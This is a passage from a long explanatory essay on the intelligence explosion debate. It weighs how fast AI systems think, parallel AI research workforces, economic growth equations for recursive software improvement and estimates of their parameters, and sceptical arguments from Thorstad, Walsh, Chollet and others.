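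Fifty tokens are about 37 words, and a fast typist manages about two words a second, so the machine wrote only about twenty times faster than a person, even though its parts were ten million times faster than neurons. The post concluded that AI systems of the time didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, partly because a brain does an estimated 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100. But that compares the total work done per second, and a system can finish a page sooner than a person without doing more work per second.

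Chip clocks have also stopped getting much faster. Bostrom's 2014 comparison used a 2-gigahertz processor, and the A100 and H100 run a little slower than that. Clock rates rose quickly until about 2005, when heat became a serious problem. Since then, designers have raised performance mostly by making chips do more at once. This weakens the speed explosion in its original form, which depends on each operation continuing to get faster. A more parallel chip can run more copies of a system, but it speeds up a single line of thought only if engineers can divide the work within each step.

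Engineers could get more speed by spending more on hardware. In a reply to the post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models calculated that a model with 175 billion connections might run about a million times faster than a brain if every connection had its own circuit, but would need about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits as an H100 chip has. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower systems that share their circuits among many tasks produce much more value from the same silicon.

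Another reader objected that a single chip with enough circuits for a whole brain would cover about two square kilometres. Light would take so long to cross it that its clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second, about 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer replied that designers could spread the circuits over thousands of smaller chips with optical links. Each chip could then have its own fast clock, but signals would still take time to travel between them.

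### How long a day's research would take

People handle information slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that people act on about 10 bits of information a second, even when typing or playing fast video games. Minsky cites a lower figure for learning. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and found that they never retained more than about 2 bits a second for long. At that rate, it would take at least four years to memorise the works of Shakespeare.

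English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a system that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 400 bits a second, about forty times the human rate. But this rate isn't a good measure of thinking, because a person may think for an hour before writing one useful line, and a language model may write thousands of words without reaching a useful result.

A better comparison is the time it takes to do a day's work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, count 500,000 tokens as one researcher-day. The figure comes from a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote about that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The speeds in the table are round numbers for illustration.

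| Tokens a second | Time to write 500,000 tokens | Speed compared with an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 3 times |
| 100 | 83 minutes | 6 times |
| 1,000 | 8 minutes | 58 times |
| 17 million | 0.03 seconds | 1 million times |

A system can also work through nights and weekends, so at 100 tokens a second it could complete 250 of these researcher-days in about two weeks. That would be a large gain for any laboratory, but far short of Minsky's millionfold speed-up, which would require one system to write about 17 million tokens a second in sequence.

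These times don't include waiting for experiments. If a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day waiting for results, a system that thinks 58 times faster still needs more than four hours to do the same work.

The token count is uncertain too, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. If a day's research takes 5 million tokens, a system writing 100 tokens a second needs almost 14 hours and is slower than the person. The count is also based on how much the models wrote, which may not be how much they would have to write to do the work as well as an expert.

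### The fast-thinking dog

A fast system may still lack ability. The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes this one of several arguments against a singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). Adapting Vinge's example of the dog, he writes that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that speed can replace them.

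This is a good objection to the idea that computers will become intelligent just by getting faster. Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as separate, and thought in 2010 that the main obstacle to human-level AI was finding the right algorithms. But the objection is weaker against an argument that starts from human-level AI, because a system at that level can already do what a capable researcher does, and running it faster would let it do more of that work in the same time.

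Chess shows that extra time can sometimes make up for weaker play. According to a comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 could match the best human players only with far more time to think. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, reached a similar level at normal playing speed by running on a supercomputer.

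Speed let chess programs examine more moves, which helped because they could score the resulting positions. Some research tasks have similar checks. A programmer can test whether new code runs faster, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof. Researchers have no comparably quick way to check whether a question is worth two years of work, so thinking about it for longer may help much less.

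Walsh's point about experience also still applies. A machine could read a medical library in a day, but observing how a new drug affects patients over ten years would still take ten years. Once one machine has learned something from experience, however, others can save time by copying what it learned.

### One fast mind or many copies

Running many copies of a system is different from running one copy very fast, but either could greatly increase the amount of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that would equal the work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

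The estimate depends on AI systems matching expert researchers without costing more to run than today's systems. If they cost ten times as much, the workforce would be a tenth the size. The estimate also includes all the company's capacity for running models, but some of that capacity serves customers, whose payments help cover the cost of the computers.

About 1.2 million copies writing 100 tokens a second would produce 10 trillion tokens a day, and so would about 120,000 copies writing 1,000 tokens a second. Either group would do 20 million researcher-days of work a day, but the smaller, faster group could finish a long chain of reasoning ten times sooner. Companies have a reason to prefer the slower copies, because chips usually produce more tokens in total when they handle many requests together.

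How much this matters depends on whether researchers can divide up the work. A million copies could test a million small changes to a program at once, but they couldn't all start on the next stage until they knew which changes worked. Twenty million researchers working for one day put in as many days as one person would in about 55,000 years, but they can't build on one another's results the way that person could build on earlier work. Chan and colleagues also expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's work, and suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

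Copies of a program could cooperate more closely than people do. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that share a goal and regularly combine their memories, so that each one knows what all the others learned in the past hour. Solomonoff argued in an afterthought to his paper that scientists exchange ideas mainly through speech, which carries little information, while the parts of a large machine could share everything in detail. He therefore thought he might have overestimated, by a factor of at least three to ten, the size of the machine needed to match the computer science community.

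Even copies that cooperate closely are likely to have the same blind spots, because they had the same training, so a million of them could all overlook the same mistake. Making each copy faster avoids the problem of dividing up the work, but a faster copy still has to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

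## The argument that AI research done by AI would feed on itself

Millions of AIs doing AI research could speed it up a great deal without causing an intelligence explosion. Good assumed that the explosion would follow. Today's defenders of the argument use equations from the economics of innovation to work out the conditions under which it would, and check those conditions against data on past AI progress.

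Chan and colleagues make the current version of the argument. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern neural networks, along with Anthropic's Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They argue that as AI systems get better at AI research, they act like extra researchers, who build better AI systems, which in turn act like even more researchers. To show that the number of researchers matters, they argue that AI companies with a tenth as many would probably make progress far more slowly than they do now.

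Engineers have long used better chips to run better chip design tools, but people have still done most of the work. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI takes on more of the tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work leading to the next one.

### Why software would improve before hardware

In this debate, software means nearly everything that improves an AI system apart from the chips. It includes the neural network's design, the training method, the training data and the programs that let a model use tools. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems took over all software research while the stock of chips stayed the same.

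The main reason to expect software to improve first is that nobody has to manufacture it. A new chip may need years of factory work, but a company can use a better training method on the chips it already has. This avoids the wait for new chips that weakened Yudkowsky's argument for a speed explosion.

AI research is also unusually easy to automate, according to Chan and colleagues. It takes place almost entirely on computers, and researchers can measure many of its results. AI companies know this work better than any other, have plenty of data on it, and would gain a large advantage over their competitors by automating it.

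AI software has already improved quickly. An OpenAI analysis cited by Forethought found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, though the figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

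These are all gains in efficiency, where a system does the same thing with less computing power. Software research also produces gains in capability, where a system does something that earlier ones couldn't. Forethought thinks capability gains have mattered more in practice, but they are much harder to measure. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model to hold a helpful conversation and adding a simple interface, and it isn't obvious how many doublings of progress that should count as.

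Efficiency gains matter more once AI does the research, because a company that needs half as much computing power to run each AI researcher can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall, but if software accounted for all of it, the AI workforce could grow a hundredfold in eight months to two years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

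### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Better software makes the AI workforce larger, but improving the software uses up the easier ideas. Forethought uses a toy model to show how these effects compete. In the model, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems.

Suppose the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires eighteen. Two systems need three months to write six papers, and four systems need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress continues, but each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last.

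Now suppose the number of papers needed for a doubling grows by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half. Two systems can write three papers in a month and a half, and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Doublings speed up if the work needed for each one grows less than twofold while the workforce doubles, and slow down if it grows more than twofold.

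Chan and colleagues write the same competition as an equation, which economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort produces the same percentage improvement each year. If β is 1, it produces only the same absolute improvement each year, so the percentage falls.

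While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives a new equation, with a constant c:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the growth equation dX/dt = g·X^φ, with φ = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up when φ is above 1, so when λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this condition as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

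We can also think of r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, so we can estimate it from the work of human researchers, before AI takes over the research. In Forethought's toy model, r is about 0.6 in the case where progress slows down and about 1.7 in the case where it speeds up.

The link between research effort and software quality is easy to justify when software improves by needing less compute to run. When it improves by becoming more capable, the modeller has to decide how many ordinary AI researchers one more capable researcher equals. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in direct proportion to software quality, and call this assumption "potentially questionable". Ord says that a model built on efficiency alone describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because it produces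 more and more researchers without making them cleverer. He treats it as a lower limit, since AI systems that can do research as well as people could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

r cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees little reason to think that this limit lies just above human ability. People are probably only the first species clever enough for science, not the cleverest possible. The first AI systems able to take over AI research will probably also need far more computation in training than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests much room for improvement. Neither point shows how fast r would fall on the way to the limit.

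### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long.

Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is roughly 10. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They start from an estimate that better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, so nine doublings take:

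4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The table compares this with a case in which r is 0.7. That case has the same starting pace and a λ of 1, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last.

| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 6.1 |
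| 3rd | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 20 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 48 |
| All nine together | 17 | 175 |

Software becomes 512 times better in both columns, but this takes less than a year and a half in the faster one and nearly fifteen years in the slower one. The early rows would be hard to tell apart in practice. The second doubling takes three and a half months in the faster column and six in the slower, and published estimates of today's doubling time already differ by more than these two figures do.

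The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is a strange result, because extra researchers usually get in one another's way, and Ord's version of the equation doesn't allow λ to go above 1. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 44 months with a λ of 0.5. Progress accelerates in every case, but a lower λ would give people more time to notice and respond.

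The starting pace could also be wrong. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, but replacing thousands of human researchers with a much larger AI workforce might speed up progress immediately. Forethought guesses that the doubling time could then drop to a month or two. All the times in the table would shrink in proportion, so if the first doubling took one month, nine doublings at an r of 1.39 would take less than four months.

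But there might be no such jump. The first AI systems to match expert researchers may do so only by using huge amounts of computing power. In Forethought's example, a system has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so ten million such systems do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

Progress that starts fast can also stay fast for a while even as it slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times better in ten months. Forethought compares that gain, very roughly, with the yearly progress of leading AI systems in 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. Once AI can do the work of its own designers, an r below 1 therefore rules out runaway progress but still allows a year of very rapid change.

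### How large r has been so far

The 17-month calculation uses average values of λ and β from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill estimated r from how fast research effort had grown and how fast software had improved in response. They measured effort by counting published papers in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through trial and reward. They measured improvement by how much the resources needed to train a system to the same standard had fallen.

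The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The ranges for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extended below it, so the data for those subfields are compatible with a loop that fades out.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that didn't rely on counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, about its share of research spending, and staff the remaining third. By this measure, research inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r comes out at about 0.96.

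That figure depends heavily on how fast software is improving. Tripling every year means doubling about every 7.5 months. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months instead, as Chan and colleagues assume, the same calculation would give an r of about 1.6. Whether the model predicts an explosion therefore depends on which of two published measurements of recent progress is used.

Forethought had earlier collected estimates of r from a wider range of fields. Epoch AI's central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought thought these figures missed some gains. Better fine-tuning and tool use might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities perhaps by another factor of two, giving a rough range of 1 to 4. It then cut this to between 0.5 and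 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing and the argument assumes it stays fixed. These adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences between the fields.

### Why the estimates may be too high or too low

The growth of computing power is the main reason to suspect that the estimates of r are too high. Researchers had more and more chips to test ideas on, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to their effort may have come from the chips. Some algorithms also help only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large systems much more than small ones. Each increase in scale may have given researchers new easy improvements to find, and they would run out of these faster if the scale stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, on one common assumption about how much experiments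 depend on computing power, all their estimates would fall by two-thirds, to below 1.

There are also reasons to think the estimates of r are too low. Most cover only the main phase of training and leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning or teaching a model to use tools. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, more capable AI systems would add more to research than the model allows.

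Errors in counting researchers can make the estimate of r too high or too low. The transformer uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models. Adding all the vision papers would include much work that had nothing to do with language. Ho and Whitfill think the missing effort probably makes their estimates too low, at least where they counted only research inside AI companies. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

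Most of the data also describe how cheaply companies can train AI systems, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply they can run them. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two. A company can use cheaper training to build a more capable system for the same money, but that again raises the question of how many researchers a better system is worth.

The equation may not hold during an intelligence explosion, because economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and an explosion would involve growth many times faster. Taken literally, it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even an unlimited number of researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and that some discoveries would have to come before others. They think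 existing data can't settle much more, and call for experiments such as randomly assigning research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

### More researchers or better ones

Counting AI researchers as if they were interchangeable leads to odd conclusions. Under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), who gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and built a model that separates the number of AI researchers from how capable they are.

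In his model, AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Progress depends on whichever of the two is weaker. If AI systems become more efficient but never learn new tasks, people still have to do the rest, and their speed limits overall progress. If the systems learn new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. An intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

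| | Central estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli took the efficiency figure from existing studies of AI progress. For capability, he used the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The evaluation group METR has found that this horizon doubles every four to seven months. Tadepalli combined this trend with an assumption about how many tasks of each length AI research involves.

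He then ran the model many times with values drawn from across these ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the runs. This is not quite a forecast, because the model covers only the thinking part of research and leaves out the possibility that companies run short of computing power for experiments or training. Within the model, whether an explosion occurs depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. Explosions occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of runs with the fastest improvement and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten.

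Tadepalli's model also drops the assumption that AI will be able to do every part of AI research, which critics of the argument often attack. Chan and colleagues, like Forethought, start their calculations from the day when it can. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep a share of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough. Ord mentions a 2025 model by Davidson and Houlden that also relaxes the assumption. In it, people and AI work together, and AI's share of the work grows as it becomes more efficient.

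### Loops that run through chips and the wider economy

Assuming a fixed stock of chips simplifies the argument, but in practice companies would keep building more. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, design better chips, and help make more chips.

The loops through hardware are slower but may be stronger. Forethought reports that each time total spending on research into AI chips doubled between 2006 and 2022, the cost of computing power halved about five times. That would mean an r of around 5, far above the estimates for software, though Forethought suspects the figure is somewhat too high. The estimate also counts all research spending, including equipment, so it doesn't show what would happen if only the number of researchers grew.

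According to Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. For example, if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. One weak link therefore weakens the whole loop. The strengths of separate loops add together, so several loops can sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. Automating research is not enough to sustain an acceleration if the links are weak, and the researchers roughly estimate that the loops are still too weak today.

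*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the whole economy. In their model, advances in one field of research help the others, so better software can speed up work on hardware, which then helps software. A richer economy can also pay for more research, which can make it richer still. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

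In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, the equations reached infinity within six years when AI did all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. This is best read as a sign of very fast growth before then. The result suggests that an r below 1 for software alone might not prevent an explosion if progress in chips and money from a growing economy made up the difference.

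Davidson and colleagues also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't change the result if automation advances quickly enough, though whether it would is an open question. Chan and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that such tasks need not prevent an explosion, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult for AI or how much they would hold back the rest.

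## The general case against a runaway

Every model of an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which nobody has measured well. Many doubters think they don't need a measurement, because they see general reasons to expect the loop to fade. Some deny that AI will reach human level, some accept human-level AI but deny that it would lead to a runaway, and others say only that believers haven't produced enough evidence. AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has weakened the case against human-level AI much more than the case against a runaway.

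### Doubts that AI will reach human level

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote an essay called "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. Engineers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045, the year Kurzweil had given for the singularity, so they didn't expect human-level AI by then.

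Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to get any further. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain was getting harder to understand as researchers learned more, because researchers found more variation every time they looked more closely.

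Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered Allen mainly by arguing that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He reasoned that most of the brain's complexity must therefore come from repeating simple patterns and from learning. This limits how long a description of the design can be, but even a short description may be very hard to find.

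AI companies made progress by training large neural networks on text, before anyone understood how the brain thinks. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes how a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This doesn't mean AI matches people across most fields, but it is strong evidence against the idea that machines can't do advanced intellectual work until scientists understand the brain.

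Some doubters take a harder line. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Newport states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is milder in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He calls superintelligence a science-fiction term that is harmless as a topic of conversation but damaging once it dominates public debate. His complaint about the debate could be fair even if the forecasts turned out to be right.

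### What Thorstad argues against

In the most careful case against a runaway, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants human-level AI for the sake of argument. The hypothesis he rejects has three parts: artificial agents become able to improve their own general intelligence; their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period; and this growth continues until it causes a fundamental break in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

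This is a demanding definition. At 2 percent growth a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most believers have faster growth in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and then goes to infinity.

A reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why the growth had to be sustained, since a few days of explosive growth might be enough. The answer was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the smartest agents and lose control of their future. On that view, a much smaller jump would be enough, and some of Thorstad's objections to a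 thousandfold increase have little force against a tenfold one.

He gives five reasons for doubt:

| Reason | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Sustained accelerating growth on this scale is an extraordinary claim. Such claims need extraordinary evidence. | Without that evidence, the hypothesis deserves little confidence. |
| Harder ideas | Research uses up the easy ideas first. AI researchers would face the same problems as human ones. | The same effort buys less and less improvement. |
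| Bottlenecks | A process depends on its slowest necessary step. Some steps in improving AI will resist speeding up. | Those steps will slow self-improvement. |
| Physical constraints | Growth needs resources and must obey physical laws. Both set limits. | Growth will slow as it approaches them. |
| Weak returns to computing | Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. | Exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power. |

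### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easier problems are solved, just as fishing gets harder in a pond that is never restocked. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on farming research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad also cites the 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so giving them to AI researchers won't remove it.

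In the best reply, another commenter under *Summary* accepts all of this but argues that progress can still accelerate if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Drug companies had no such feedback loop, because a new heart medicine doesn't create more chemists, whereas better AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Thorstad acknowledges that several models used to argue for an explosion already include diminishing returns. The disagreement is therefore about how steeply returns diminish, which r measures.

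Two sceptics have given figures that imply a value for r. The futurist Ramez Naam, who returned to the subject in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), argued in earlier posts that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence. Doubling the work would then multiply intelligence by only about 1.4. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a mind only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. But this calculation assumes the AI starts from nothing, when it could keep improving its own design. If intelligence depends on the total work done, quadrupling that work doubles intelligence, so r is 0.5.

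François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, reached a gloomier conclusion with a simulation. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he set up a fixed pool of discoveries, each with a random impact and difficulty. Researchers took turns choosing the discoveries that gave the most impact for a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, and that a self-improving AI might start fast but would soon stagnate.

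His figures suggest something milder than an exponential fall, which would remove the same fraction each time. They fall by 61 percent and then by 21 percent. The running total rises roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, which again means that quadrupling the effort doubles the result and r is 0.5. If an AI's research speed rose in proportion to that total, its progress would be linear, neither exploding nor stagnating, until good discoveries ran short.

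Most published estimates of r for AI software are well above 0.5, but Ho and Whitfill's would drop to about 0.4 to 0.6 under their more pessimistic assumption about computing power. The sceptics' guess is therefore still possible, though neither Naam's square nor Chollet's random pool is based on data on AI research.

Toby Walsh gives a simpler version of the argument. If each improvement is half as large as the last, an AI can improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence, as when a system that starts at 100 gains 50, then 25, then 12.5 and so on. But this limit depends on the gains halving, and diminishing returns don't by themselves imply a ceiling. If each gain were 90 percent of the last, the system would get almost to 600, and if the gains were 50 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, it would eventually pass any level.

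### Slow steps and final limits

Bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If engineers make nine-tenths of the work instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Making that nine-tenths a hundred times faster already makes the whole about nine times faster, so speeding it up further adds little.

This is a good objection to a thousandfold speed-up, but a tenfold one would still fit a decade of AI research into a year. The slow tenth may also shrink if AI systems keep learning new tasks, as they do in Tadepalli's model. Thorstad's argument requires some steps to stay slow permanently, or at least long enough to matter. His examples come mostly from hardware, such as mining, power supply and chip factories, but companies can improve software without waiting for any of these.

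His physical constraints also come from chips. Packing in more transistors creates heat that is hard to remove, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the handheld computer company Palm, made the general argument in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. He argued that a computer that could design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but there are limits to how big and fast computers can be, so we would just reach those limits a bit sooner.

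Hawkins is surely right that there is a limit, but the argument doesn't show where it is. If the ceiling were a thousand times above today's level, growth could double about ten times before it had to stop. "A bit sooner" also leaves out how much sooner, which is the main question. Reaching in three years a point that would have taken people three hundred is exactly what many writers mean by a singularity.

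Walsh adds that intelligence might have limits, like the limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships that seems linked to the size of the human brain. He admits that human intelligence may be far below such a limit but sees little reason to think it is. The argument therefore does not settle how large a jump in intelligence is possible.

Walsh also points out that the work needed to solve some problems grows so quickly with their size that much faster computers help only a little. Suppose a delivery company finds the shortest route through 20 stops by checking every possible order. A computer 500 times faster could handle 22 stops in the same time, and one 11,000 times faster could handle only 23. Other problems have no general solution, however fast the computer. But as Walsh says, such results mostly concern the worst case, and shortcuts often work well. In 2006, researchers found the shortest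 tour through 85,900 points without checking every order. Nobody has shown that improving AI systems requires solving the worst cases, and people have improved these systems without doing so.

AI progress since 2025 has little bearing on any of these objections. A system that proves theorems is still subject to the laws of physics, and rapid progress today doesn't show how far away the limits are.

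### Whether more computing power makes machines smarter

Thorstad's argument about weak returns draws on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

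The weak point in the charge of weak returns is that it depends partly on which scale the critic picks. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as many. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Walsh makes the same point about intelligence in general, noting that exponential growth on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one.

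Thorstad invited believers to suggest a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. The time horizon of leading AI systems on certain software tasks is now a candidate. According to Williams, it has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019, and every three or four months since 2024. This seriously weakens the claim that computing power produces only linear progress, although AI companies also changed their methods and training data over those years.

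Test results can still overstate what AI systems can do. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that laboratories pay for training data that looks almost identical to well-known tests, which makes rising scores less remarkable. Thorstad also asked for a reason to think that a given gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and time horizons don't provide one.

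### Chalmers's example and Bostrom's fraction

Chalmers assumed such a link. His premises were that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and that people will build a system more intelligent than themselves. It follows that each system can design a successor that improves on it by at least the same proportion, so intelligence explodes if the rounds are quick enough. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their intelligence was fairly small, but Turing's designs led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

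Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were still available, so it can't show that the pattern would hold through many rounds. Intelligence is also different from skill at designing computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing them. Both points are convincing, but they are weaker against recent versions of the argument, which use years of data and measure research output instead of intelligence.

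Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

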